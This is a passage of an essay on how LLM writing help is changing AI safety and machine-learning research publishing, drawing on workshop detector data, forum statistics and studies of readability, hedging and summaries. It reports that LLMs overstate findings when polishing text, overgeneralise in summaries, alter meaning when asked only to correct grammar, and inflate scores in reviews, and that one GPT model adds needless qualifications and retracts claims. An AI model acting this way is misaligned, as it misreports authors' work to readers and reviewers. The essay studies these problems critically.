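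An author also gives up little by submitting to a workshop. This one is non-archival, so a paper can appear there and still go to a conference or journal later. The organisers' announcement, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, welcomed work at any stage, so unfinished work belongs there. A researcher with a half-developed idea and an agent that can write it up overnight has little reason not to submit it.

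### What the detector found in the papers

The chairs scored papers with the same version of Pangram and the same threshold that the NeurIPS position paper track had used. A paper's score is again the share of its passages that Pangram flags.

AI-generated writing became more common from one edition of the workshop to the next. Papers that Pangram flagged heavily were accepted much less often than papers it classified as human-written. More than 90% of the spotlight papers, the small group the workshop selected as its best, had Pangram scores below 25%. Scores were higher in lower tiers and highest among rejected papers.

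The workshop had room for about 200 posters at the conference, but in 2026, if a paper was good enough and there was no room for it, the chairs accepted it as a virtual poster. Papers that reached the reviewers and were still rejected were therefore rejected for quality, at least in the area chair's opinion, rather than for lack of space.

The detector can't show that AI assistance makes research worse, because it responds only to wording. Ronacher (2026) describes how the company trained it in *Interpreting Pangram*. The developers started with texts they knew people had written, had an LLM write a new text on the same topic as each one, and also had it edit parts of the originals. Since the human and AI texts in a pair share a topic, the detector mostly has to learn the difference in style. Ronacher, a software developer, adds that people who use an LLM as a writing assistant will probably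 have seen Pangram score their posts as 100% AI, "even though you don't feel like they are".

The researcher who built a monitor to catch sabotage could stage all 50 attempts herself, read every transcript, dictate her findings and let an LLM write them up, and her paper might score 100%. If another researcher had an agent do all the research, misunderstood the results and described them in his own words, his paper would score close to zero.

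Several things could explain why heavily flagged papers did badly. Some authors probably had little to report and used an LLM to fill the pages. Inexperienced researchers may use LLMs more and would have written weaker papers anyway. Reviewers may also recognise LLM-written prose and mark it down, whatever they think of the experiments. The chairs' figures don't separate these explanations. Doing so would require giving reviewers the same research in two wordings.

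It is also easy to read too much into the spotlight papers' low scores. A paper with 12 passages can have two flagged and still score below 25%. Pangram also misses a good deal of AI-worded text. The company claims a miss rate of only 0.34%, according to Ronacher, but Nakajima and Mizuno's tests of the version the chairs used found a much higher rate. Nor does a low score rule out heavy use of AI in the research itself. Agents may have written all of a spotlight paper's code and run all its experiments.

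The scores support a narrower conclusion. At this workshop in 2026, experts were much less likely to think a paper worth accepting if it read as almost entirely AI-generated.

### The 59 desk rejections

Before review began, the chairs used Pangram to flag abstracts that looked heavily AI-generated and ran an automated check of every paper's bibliography for fabricated citations. One of the chairs then looked at each flagged paper. They desk-rejected 59 of the 801 submissions (7%), and only for incomprehensible abstracts or egregious fabricated citations.

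The NeurIPS position paper track, which prohibited heavy AI use, desk-rejected a far larger share of submissions, about 18%. At the interpretability workshop, an author could have an LLM write the entire abstract and still get a review, as long as a chair could understand it.

Part of the high AI use among desk-rejected papers is a product of the selection, because the chairs looked for incomprehensible abstracts only among papers that Pangram had flagged. An equally incomprehensible abstract written without AI would have passed the screen, unless the paper was caught through its bibliography. This selection effect doesn't apply to the papers that reviewers rejected later, which also had high scores.

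The 59 are only the clearest cases. The chairs say that plenty of AI-generated material still reached the reviewers, many of whom complained about the time they spent on low-effort papers. The chairs read hundreds of abstracts between them and, though they are specialists in the subject, often read one three times without working out what it claimed or contributed.

That report is worrying because an abstract should be the easiest part of a paper to follow. A reviewer can refute a false claim, but one who still can't tell what the claim is after three readings has to either spend another hour on it or reject a paper that may contain a real result.

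Outsiders can't judge the abstracts for themselves, though. The chairs asked for permission to publish the high-scoring ones, and nearly all the authors refused. Instead, the chairs had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring abstracts and list recurring differences, which they illustrated with paraphrased phrases. Readers can get some idea of the style from this, but they can't check whether the abstracts were as empty as they seemed. Some might have contained a sensible idea under a lot of jargon. Specialists surely also fail to understand some abstracts that people wrote unaided, and it would help to know how often.

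The chairs don't want researchers to give up AI, which they think can help with finding bugs, making figures and surveying earlier work. They think its help with wording matters most to people whose first language isn't English. But they expect authors to know what is in their papers and be able to defend it. To encourage this, they suggest that venues publish authors' names for every submission, including rejected ones, after the anonymous review, as ICLR already does. Venues could also publish detector scores and warnings about suspicious references, they add. This might well deter researchers who hope to stay in the field, but it may not deter someone who submits six papers in the hope that one is accepted.

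### AI in the reviews

Almost every review from the 2024 edition read as human-written. By 2026, Pangram flagged at least one passage as AI-written in half of all reviews, and every passage in 17%.

Scores for reviews are cruder than scores for papers. The chairs ran the detector separately on each field of the review form, and most fields were short enough to make only one or two passages. A review with three passages can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. It also takes much less AI text to flag all of a three-passage review than all of a paper. Some of the 17% may come from reviewers who read the paper carefully and asked an LLM to turn their rough notes into polite paragraphs, and some from reviewers who uploaded the PDF and pasted back the answer, because the detector would not distinguish between the two.

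The chairs then looked at whether AI-assisted reviews were more generous. They kept only papers and reviews that Pangram classified confidently, meaning that it classified every passage of a review, or at least three-quarters of a paper's passages, the same way. AI-generated papers got an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI-generated reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones.

These averages cover different sets of papers, so the AI-generated reviews may have been of better papers. The chairs therefore compared the two kinds of review within each of 24 AI-generated papers that had received at least one of each. On average, the AI-generated reviews gave these papers a recommendation score 1.38 points higher, and they also gave higher ratings on all four of the form's component scores.

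With only 24 papers, chance could have moved that average a good deal. How much depends on how far two reviews of the same paper usually differ. If the differences had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error would be

2 / √24 ≈ 0.41,

and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to about 2.2 points. On that assumption AI-generated reviews really were more favourable to these papers, but the gap could be a third of the reported size or half as large again. The comparison across different papers gave a gap of 0.74, which is another reason not to lean on the exact figure.

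The cause of the gap is also uncertain. LLMs may prefer prose that resembles their own, or they may score all papers generously. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the gap on AI-generated papers with the gap on human-written ones. Reviewers also weren't randomly assigned to use an LLM, and those who hand a review to one may be people who would otherwise have skimmed the paper and given it a generous score.

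Even so, a gap of this size could affect a decision. Suppose every paper gets three reviews and 17% of reviews, distributed at random, are AI-generated. Then about 43% of papers (1 − 0.83³) would have at least one AI-generated review. If an AI-generated review scores a paper 1.38 points higher than the human review it replaces, the paper's average rises by 0.46. An area chair who reads the reviews can correct for this, and something evidently did correct for it at the workshop, because heavily AI-generated papers were still accepted much less often than others.

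### The forums

A good deal of alignment research never goes through a workshop or a conference, and much of it appears on LessWrong. Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, ran Pangram on 160 LessWrong posts per year, half by established users and half by new ones.

| Authors | Flagged in 2024 | Flagged in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 16% | 74% |
| Established users | 3% | 6% |

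False alarms can't account for the 74%. Ruby, who works on the site, wanted to be fair to new users who insisted that they hadn't used AI, and to win the bounty for catching Pangram in a mistake. So the test included 1,226 passages from before 2020, by 658 authors, chosen because they seemed likely to fool the detector. Pangram flagged none of them, nor any of another 631 passages from 2020 to 2022. With no errors on the 1,226, the true false alarm rate on text like this is very probably below 0.3%. This is reassuring for the workshop figures too, since old LessWrong posts are about the closest thing to a large sample of alignment prose from before ChatGPT.

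The increase among new users is far too big to be chance, but the increase among established users might be due to chance, because 3% and 6% of 80 posts are only about two and five posts. The 95% confidence interval for the 2026 figure is roughly 3% to 14%.

The site's rules affect both numbers. LessWrong doesn't allow first-time writers to use any AI text, so most of the new users in the sample seem to have broken the rule, knowingly or not. Moderators screen these submissions and many are never shown to readers, so the share readers see is much smaller than the 74% found among submissions.

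For established users the bias probably goes the other way. LessWrong also automatically rejects their posts if the detector score is above a threshold, which it lowered when it extended the rule to them. An established author who likes to draft with an LLM now has good reason to rewrite the text, label it as AI output or publish it somewhere else. In a comment on LessWrong's policy, one user admitted to substantial LLM assistance with several widely read posts, and said that if labels had been required, they would in practice have broken the rule or posted on a personal blog. The 6% excludes text that moved elsewhere and posts that an LLM reworded too lightly for Pangram to detect.

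LessWrong carries posts on many subjects, and Ruby's samples weren't limited to AI safety research. The figure for the Alignment Forum is unknown. It is likely to be closer to 6% than to 74% because most people who can post there directly are established researchers, but this is a guess.

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement that also hosts writing on AI safety, may eventually offer better data. Since July 2026 it has run Pangram on new posts and labelled them in bands, from no label to almost entirely AI-written. Before that it relied on authors to disclose their use of AI, but according to the EA Forum (2026), some users added disclosures they didn't need, while others posted low-effort AI text under a note claiming that they had substantially edited it. Anyone could now count the labels, but the totals are not yet known. A count would be somewhat low, because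 the moderators set the bands so that posts with a small amount of AI writing may get no label.

### Journals, preprints and company reports

The workshop's figures shouldn't be generalized to the rest of the field. The workshop is open to early work from anyone, and an agent can run a small interpretability experiment on a publicly available model without much help. A journal that expects a finished argument will attract different authors, and probably fewer submissions with little chance of acceptance. The figures for conceptual work might be higher or lower. It needs no experiments, so it is even easier to generate. The nearest comparison is the position paper track at NeurIPS, where the number of papers scoring 100% surprised the chairs, though most of those papers were unrelated to alignment.

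The share of AI-assisted writing in safety papers on arXiv is unknown. It is unlikely to be much below a quarter, the share of sections that Li and colleagues' detector flagged across arXiv in early 2026. This is because safety papers come mostly from computer science, where authors use LLMs more than average.

The figure is also unknown for the documents that AI companies publish about their own models, such as risk reports and system cards. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes how the company tested it. The closest thing to evidence is the comment on LessWrong's policy, whose author listed *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) among the posts that had substantial LLM help. In that post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had changed its research strategy. The post has eight authors and readers took it seriously, so heavy LLM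 assistance extends beyond newcomers with nothing to report. A research team's forum post may be a poor guide to risk reports, though, because more people handle a risk report and it may have legal consequences.

System cards and risk reports are public, so anyone could run an AI-text detector such as Pangram on them. Pangram rarely flags human writing, so a high score would be evidence of AI writing. A low score would be hard to interpret, because employees presumably draft with their own company's models, sometimes with versions nobody outside the company has used, and Pangram may miss much of what those models write.

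## Does AI assistance make research writing clearer?

"Clearer" can mean that the English is correct, that the text is easy to read, or that readers get an accurate idea of what the authors found. LLMs help a lot with correct English, and readers tend to find polished text slightly easier to read. But an LLM can make a sentence smoother and less accurate, as one did when it wrote that a monitor that caught 41 of 50 sabotage attempts "reliably detected sabotage". How often this happens depends on the model and what the author asks it to do.

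### Correct English

Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025), in *Bridging Language Barriers*, cite an estimate that 97% of academic research appears in English. Earlier work they draw on suggests that non-native English speakers put more effort into writing, fare worse in review and pay a lot for editing. An LLM that corrects their grammar at almost no cost is valuable to them, even if it does nothing else.

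Dalaman and colleagues looked for signs that the language gap is closing. They collected 1.25 million arXiv abstracts from 2018 to November 2024 and had GPT-4o classify each author as a native or non-native English speaker from the author's name. They checked 100 of these classifications by hand and found about 90% were correct. They then forecast how the abstracts would have changed without ChatGPT and compared the forecast with the actual abstracts.

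One of the study's measures is vocabulary variety, the number of different words in an abstract divided by its total number of words. Before ChatGPT, abstracts by native speakers scored highest and those by non-native speakers scored lowest. By November 2024, non-native speakers had caught up. Their ratio was about 0.017 above the forecast, while there was no clear effect for native speakers.

In an abstract of average length, 0.017 amounts to two or three more distinct words. The gap was never large. Over the whole period the averages were 0.634 and 0.628, a difference of about one word per abstract. An abstract full of grammatical mistakes can also have a varied vocabulary. The convergence is good evidence that LLMs changed non-native speakers' writing more than native speakers', but only weak evidence that non-native speakers' English became more correct.

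Feng and colleagues studied 69,209 health informatics articles and found little support for the suspicion that authors who lean on an LLM have less to report. They trained a classifier on original abstracts and LLM rewrites, then used it to sort the articles published since ChatGPT's release. The assisted articles more often had a first author based outside the English-speaking world. They also stuck more closely to the usual language of their topics and cited more references, from a wider range of subjects. They were not consistently cited more or less over equal periods after publication, and they appeared in journals with a higher average impact factor.

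In the health informatics collection, assistance wasn't a mark of weaker scholarship, although heavily flagged papers did badly at the interpretability workshop. These findings are compatible because the collection contains only published articles, so the comparison leaves out any that editors rejected for having little to report. Feng and colleagues also set their classifier to label an article as assisted only at fairly high confidence, so their "unassisted" group must include many articles lightly edited with AI, which would hide small differences.

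### Ease of reading

*Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 823,798 arXiv abstracts in computer science, mathematics and physics from 2014 to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, words got longer, sentence structure got simpler, connecting words became rarer, readability scores fell and emotionally coloured language increased. Many people know the study for its finding of "hyperbole", a word from the headline of Times Higher Education's *AI’s hyperbole ‘making journal abstracts harder to read’* (2025). That description fits some of the words that became more common, such as "exceptional" and "pivotal", but not others, such as "primarily".

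Chengzhi Zhang, one of the researchers, told Times Higher Education that LLMs do more good than harm in academic writing and improve "the readability of papers". That is the opposite of what the scores suggest, but Zhang may still be right, because readability scores are crude. A common one, the Automated Readability Index, is

4.71 × (characters / words) + 0.5 × (words / sentences) − 21.43

and the result is supposed to be the US school grade a reader needs. Dalaman and colleagues found that by late 2024 abstracts by non-native speakers scored 0.88 grades above the forecast, and those by native speakers 0.56.

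A small change in wording can produce a rise of that size. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) found that "utilize" was becoming more common in computational linguistics papers and "use" less common. Replacing "use" with "utilize" once in a 20-word sentence adds four letters, which raises the score by 4.71 × 4 / 20 = 0.94 grades, though a specialist needs no extra schooling to understand the longer word. Researchers also disagree about whether a higher grade is bad. Dalaman and colleagues treat it as a sign of more sophisticated writing, while Bao and colleagues conclude that abstracts are getting harder to read.

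*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) reports longer words and lower readability scores in four more collections of abstracts. The changes were strongest in the parts of arXiv on AI and language models, so they probably affect safety papers too. But sentences were also less deeply nested, which should make them easier to follow. Finding out which change matters more would require asking readers.

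Miletić and Falk compared 37,760 papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. They also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022, with prompts based on those their colleagues and students used. The model made many of the same style changes that had appeared in the real papers, which is good evidence that LLMs caused them. Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 of the original passages with their rewrites. On a scale from −2 (strongly prefer the original) to 2 (strongly prefer the rewrite), the average was 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement, and 0.08 for trustworthiness. The trustworthiness result could easily be chance.

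That preference is modest, and the raters still chose the original in many pairs. Miletić and Falk also picked the pairs from among those that differed most, so a typical polish may make less difference to readers. The five raters they interviewed afterwards were mostly negative about LLM writing, even though the ratings overall favoured it.

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with 69 people who had a background in machine learning. It compared each paper's original abstract with a version edited by an LLM and one that an LLM wrote from the full paper. Readers rated the edited abstracts clearest and the fully generated ones least clear. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by current standards, so a newer model might write a much better abstract from scratch. Its instructions also included a publisher's advice to use short, direct sentences.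 Some of the improvement may come from that advice, which the original authors may never have seen.

Both rating studies used papers that people had written and published before ChatGPT, so nearly every passage had a point for the LLM to preserve. Polishing the prose can't help a paper with no clear finding, which may be why the workshop's chairs found some abstracts incomprehensible.

All the raters were also specialists. Officials and journalists read safety research too, and their experience could be quite different. According to *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025), LLMs may help more people write papers while making the prose denser and harder for outsiders to read.

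### Faithfulness to the findings

Here is a constructed example. An interpretability team has found a feature, a pattern of activity inside a model, that seems to have something to do with lying. They write:

> Suppressing the feature cut false answers from 40% to 22% on 200 prompts in one model, which suggests that the feature may play a part in deception.

An LLM makes the sentence more direct:

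> Suppressing the feature cut false answers from 40% to 22% on 200 prompts in one model, which shows that it plays a key part in deception.

The numbers are all still right, so a co-author who checks them will find nothing wrong. But a reader would now conclude that the team had ruled out other explanations, which it hadn't. The feature might just make the model guess when it is unsure. Without it, the model would answer "I don't know" more often and give fewer false answers, even if none of them had been lies. An engineer who trusted the edited sentence might use this feature to build a lie detector that flags honest guesses and misses confident lies.

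Hedges have become rarer in machine learning papers. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) counted words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" in the abstracts of 44,946 papers from four conferences, including NeurIPS and ICLR. The rate fell by 23%, from 1.88 per 1,000 words before ChatGPT to 1.45 afterwards. That is a drop from one such word in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed. Interpretability is among the ten most common keywords in the collection, so these papers are fairly close to safety research.

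Jang and colleagues think hedging probably declined because LLMs remove cautious wording. The timing fits, and the decline appears at NeurIPS and ICLR separately, so it isn't due to a changing mix of conferences. But the field's subject matter also changed a lot over the same years, and counting words can't show whether the missing hedges were needed.

In a preliminary test for *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for writing papers with LLM help, two models were asked to make invented paragraphs that were already suitably hedged "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions strengthened the claims in some way beyond what the data supported. However, asking for "compelling" prose invites overstatement, and at least one of the models, gpt-4o-mini, was old.

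Models can also change an author's meaning when given narrower requests, such as correcting grammar. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student thought the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks, and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, instructed to correct the grammar, removed "perhaps" and changed the student's reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which doesn't support the conclusion. The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have encouraged larger changes, and student essays aren't research papers. Still, an author who asks only for grammar correction can't assume that the model will leave the claims unchanged.

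### Overgeneralised summaries

The largest test of faithfulness concerns summaries, so it matters both to authors who have an LLM draft the abstract and to readers who read an LLM's summary instead of the paper. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models and checked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion: applying a result to a whole category instead of the group studied, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

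In one trial, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. In LLaMA 3.3's output, this became "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The same overgeneralization in safety research would turn "the monitor caught 41 of 50 sabotage attempts by one model" into "monitors catch sabotage".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The summaries contained them far more often, and for three of these four models a request to avoid inaccuracies made matters worse:

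| Model | Broad conclusions after a plain request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

People are less likely than LLMs to overgeneralise when they summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee compared LLM summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the LLM summaries. One possible explanation, from *Generics in science communication* (2026), is that LLMs treat sweeping statements about whole categories as more credible than people do.

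Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, and some surely were, since a change of tense is often harmless. They finished collecting summaries in March 2025, so none of the models they tested is recent.

### Too much caution

Recent GPT models can err in the opposite direction. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. They counted the qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph and tracked what happened to each of the authors' claims. These are the results for four of the models:

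| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words, in paragraphs analysing results | Claims softened, all paragraphs | Claims retracted, all paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |

A retraction here means that the revised text denies the authors' claim as they made it. In one paragraph, the authors wrote that the journal eLife's summaries simplify research more than other summaries do. GPT-6-astra changed this to "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". The paper's readability scores supported the authors' claim, but the model was given only that paragraph.

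Two PhD students compared a sample of GPT-6-astra's changes with the full papers. Both considered 18 of the changes to be retractions, and they agreed that 13 of these were warranted and only one was unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60 from three models, and both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. An author who asks GPT-6-astra to prepare a paper for review may therefore get some real overclaims corrected, but also many redundant qualifications.

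What the writer asks for makes a big difference. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the models added unsupported qualifications, and even GPT-6-astra kept nearly all the claims. When they asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph without mentioning review, GPT-6-astra added about 80% as many unsupported qualifications as when they mentioned it. Polishing therefore looks like the safer request, but these measures detect only weakened claims, so they would miss a polish that changed "suggests" to "demonstrates".

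Excess caution also makes a text harder to read. Four PhD students rated GPT-6-astra's rewrites of 20 paragraphs. For each paragraph, they saw either a polished version or one meant to address reviewers' likely concerns. On a seven-point scale, ease of reading averaged 5.75 for the polished versions and 5.05 for the others. The writer also seemed less certain in the second kind, at 3.38 out of 5 compared with 4.35. Everyone answered the comprehension questions correctly for both versions, so the extra qualifications may affect readers' effort more than their understanding, though the questions may have been too easy to show a difference.

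In the constructed example, an overcautious edit might end with "these results do not by themselves establish that the feature plays any part in deception". That is true, but because of it, a reader deciding what to study next might pass over a promising lead.

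## Can readers still judge research by its prose?

Good prose used to be modest evidence of good research, because it took effort and skill. An author who spent a week rewriting her paper had probably taken care over the experiments too, and people who understand a result find it easier to explain. Economists call this a costly signal, and readers can infer quality from it only while weak candidates find it harder to produce than strong ones do. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) calls the written paper "proof of work" and argues that generative AI has broken the link between fluent text and the work behind it.

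Prose has always been a rough guide to the quality of research. Some excellent researchers write badly, and many write in a second language. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites the economist Ellison's older distinction between a paper's importance and the craftsmanship of its presentation, and polished prose has only ever been direct evidence of the craftsmanship.

### An illustration with invented numbers

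In a hypothetical set of 1,000 papers, 300 are sound and 700 are weak. Before LLMs, 80% of the sound papers (240) and 20% of the weak ones (140) are polished, so a polished paper has a 240 / 380 = 63% chance of being sound. After LLMs, 90% of the sound papers (270) and 85% of the weak ones (595) are polished, so the chance falls to 270 / 865 = 31%, almost the same as the 30% chance for a paper picked at random.

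| | Sound papers with polish | Weak papers with polish | Chance that a polished paper is sound | Chance that an unpolished paper is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before LLMs | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| After LLMs | 90% | 85% | 31% | 22% |

By Bayes' rule, seeing that a paper is polished multiplies the odds that it is sound by the first column divided by the second. That ratio drops from 4 to about 1.06, so polish becomes nearly useless as evidence even though writing improves in both groups. A reader who still trusted polished papers would now accept 595 weak ones instead of 140. If weak papers became polished more often than sound ones, the ratio would fall below 1 and polish would count against a paper.

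### Do LLM users write more papers?

Readers rely on quick cues like prose when they have too much to read, so it matters whether LLMs also increase the number of papers. In the best-known study of this question, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024: 1.2 million from arXiv, 221,000 from bioRxiv and 676,000 from SSRN, a repository for social science, law and the humanities.

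To infer who used LLMs, they applied the mixture model of Liang and colleagues to each abstract, using GPT-3.5 rewrites as examples of LLM-written text. They flagged a preprint as LLM-assisted if the model estimated that an LLM had modified more than 10% of its abstract. They dated an author's adoption of LLMs to the month of her first flagged preprint. Then they compared her monthly output before and after that date with the output of authors who had no flagged preprints.

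After adoption, output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to the comparison authors. Gains across groups ranged from 23.7%, for arXiv authors with names classed as Caucasian at institutions in English-speaking countries, to 89.3%, for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. In a separate estimate, arXiv authors who had averaged 2.4 preprints in 2022 gained about 0.8 a year.

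These figures leave out arXiv's main AI categories, where most safety papers appear, because AI research was growing fast anyway. When Kusumegi and colleagues included those papers, the arXiv estimate rose to about 48%. They also studied only authors with at least four preprints from 2018 to 2021, so the results don't cover newcomers.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) show in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that dating adoption this way, from an author's first flagged preprint, can produce an apparent rise in output even if LLMs have no effect. If a detector flagged 20% of preprints at random, a month in which an author posted four would have a 59% chance of containing a flag, against 20% for a month with one. The month before an author's first flag contains no flags by definition, so it tends to be a slow month. Because that month serves as the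 baseline, ordinary later months look productive. Under a standard model of how many preprints people post per month, output would appear to rise by 25%, since 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

Renault and colleagues then repeated the analysis on arXiv data. When they used an LLM detector to identify adoption, the average rise was 0.36 on their model's logarithmic scale. It was 0.37 when they treated ordinary words ("data", "paper" or "find") as the sign of adoption, and 0.30 when they assigned flags at random. Even in a period before ChatGPT, using the detector gave a rise of 0.11.

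In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), Kusumegi and colleagues accept that the bias is real but argue that it explains only part of the rise. Flagging papers at random, at the detector's rate of 14.7%, gives a rise about 13% smaller than the detector does. They also compared the output of authors flagged in 2023 in early 2024 with their output in early 2022, which keeps the slow month out of the baseline. Output was 17% higher, though this comparison has no control group. Another test found a 7% rise, using a control group that should make the estimate too low.

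The two teams also interpret one earlier result differently. When Kusumegi and colleagues raised the threshold for calling an abstract LLM-assisted from 10% to 50%, the arXiv estimate fell from 36% to 20%. They thought it fell because the stricter threshold put LLM users into the comparison group. Renault and colleagues point out that fewer flags also mean less bias, which could also explain the drop. The reply gives some support to Kusumegi and colleagues' explanation, because the gap between the detector and random flags grew at the stricter threshold.

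LLM users probably posted more preprints, but a gain of 7% to 25% is more credible than 36%. We still don't know how much of that gain LLMs caused, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a researcher with three nearly finished papers may start using an LLM because she is about to post a lot. The detector also checks only abstracts, misses LLM text that authors have edited heavily, and can't identify which co-author used the LLM.

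More recent evidence from journals points the same way. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025) followed 107,418 social and behavioural scientists. Those who began using more LLM marker words published 72% more peer-reviewed articles in 2025 than similar authors who didn't, up from 19% more in 2023. The average prestige of the journals they published in rose by only about 1%. This study doesn't depend on the month in which an author was first flagged, but its LLM users were also self-selected. Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) attributes nearly all of the increase to papers with AI-written text.

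### Complex prose and weaker papers

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether complex writing still went with better research. They measured complexity with the Flesch score, a readability formula based on word and sentence length. Their proxy for quality was whether a preprint had been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Preprints with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published if they had no detected LLM help, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, the part of the study closest to AI safety.

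The reversal is small, though it has had a lot of attention. If one arXiv abstract is 20 points more complex than another, its odds of publication are about 8% higher when no LLM was involved and 16% lower when one was. Once Kusumegi and colleagues adjust for field and month of posting, the odds are roughly 4% higher and 4% lower. For a paper with an even chance of publication, that is a change of one percentage point. At ICLR, where ratings run from 1 to 10, the same 20-point difference goes with a rating about 0.1 points higher without an LLM and slightly less than 0.1 points lower with one. Complexity was never nearly as informative as polish is in the invented example.

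Complex prose isn't necessarily good prose, either. The reversal came mainly from longer words and much less from sentence length. Mathijs de Vaan, one of the researchers, said in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* that poor writing goes with poorer research in human-written papers, but that loosely describes a finding about syllables. At *Organization Science*, more readable submissions did slightly better with editors.

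The results also suggest that complex LLM prose didn't fool reviewers much. Publication and review scores both depend on reviewers' opinions, so if long words had impressed reviewers, the LLM-assisted papers with the longest words should have done well. Reviewers may have noticed that these papers had little substance, or they may have just disliked the prose.

At *Organization Science*, heavy AI use looks like a bad sign in itself. Gartenberg and colleagues ran Pangram on the abstracts and compared the editors' decisions:

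| AI score of the abstract | Rejected without review | Invited to revise and resubmit |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 44% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 39% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 57% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 70% | 3.2% |

This resembles the pattern at the interpretability workshop. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer made a significant difference to the decision. Perhaps authors who submit papers worded largely by AI would have done badly without it too.

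Readers may therefore have gained a new cue, AI-sounding prose, as they lost the old one. Relying on it is unfair, because many of the people it catches have a good reason to want help. The title of one study gives its main finding: *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025). Authors can also easily remove the cue by editing the text or switching to a model with a less familiar style.

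### Wider reference lists

A varied reference list is another traditional sign of effort, and LLMs seem to have changed that too. After adopting LLMs, researchers tracked in the *Science* study cited 11.9% more books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and slightly less cited. Kusumegi and colleagues set out to test the common worry that LLMs would push everyone towards the same famous papers, and these results run against it.

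Their second test uses 246 million visits to arXiv papers and avoids the problem of working out when people adopted AI. Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, so they compared visitors from Bing with those from Google before and after the change. Bing users began opening books at a 26% higher rate, and they also began opening newer papers.

This is good news if authors read what they find. But the study counted only references that the researchers could match to real works, and according to AIChE, they couldn't evaluate whether the citations were appropriate. An author can now cite a relevant-looking book without opening it, so a broad bibliography is weaker evidence of broad reading than it used to be.

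### What happened to job applications

Readers can't see how long a scientist spent on a paper, but Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for small jobs with a short proposal and a price, records how long each application took. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used those records and had an LLM score how well each proposal was tailored to the job.

Before LLMs, workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals, and those who wrote more tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250.

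By 2024 that had dropped to $15, and tailoring no longer predicted a five-star job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less time. Time spent still predicted success, but employers couldn't see how long an applicant had spent. Proposals varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much from the differences.

This case is close to the invented example, but its outcomes are real. The comparison with research is imperfect. Employers had valued tailoring, but Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that they had ever paid extra for good writing in general. The average application also took a minute and a half, whereas a sceptical reader has much more to examine in a paper.

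Employers then put more weight on reputation, which may be a warning for science. A reputation score one standard deviation better was worth about $28 before LLMs and $46 afterwards. Yet in Galdin and Silbert's model of the market before LLMs, reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in workers' ability. When the researchers simulated that market without informative proposals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

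### Who loses when reputation counts for more

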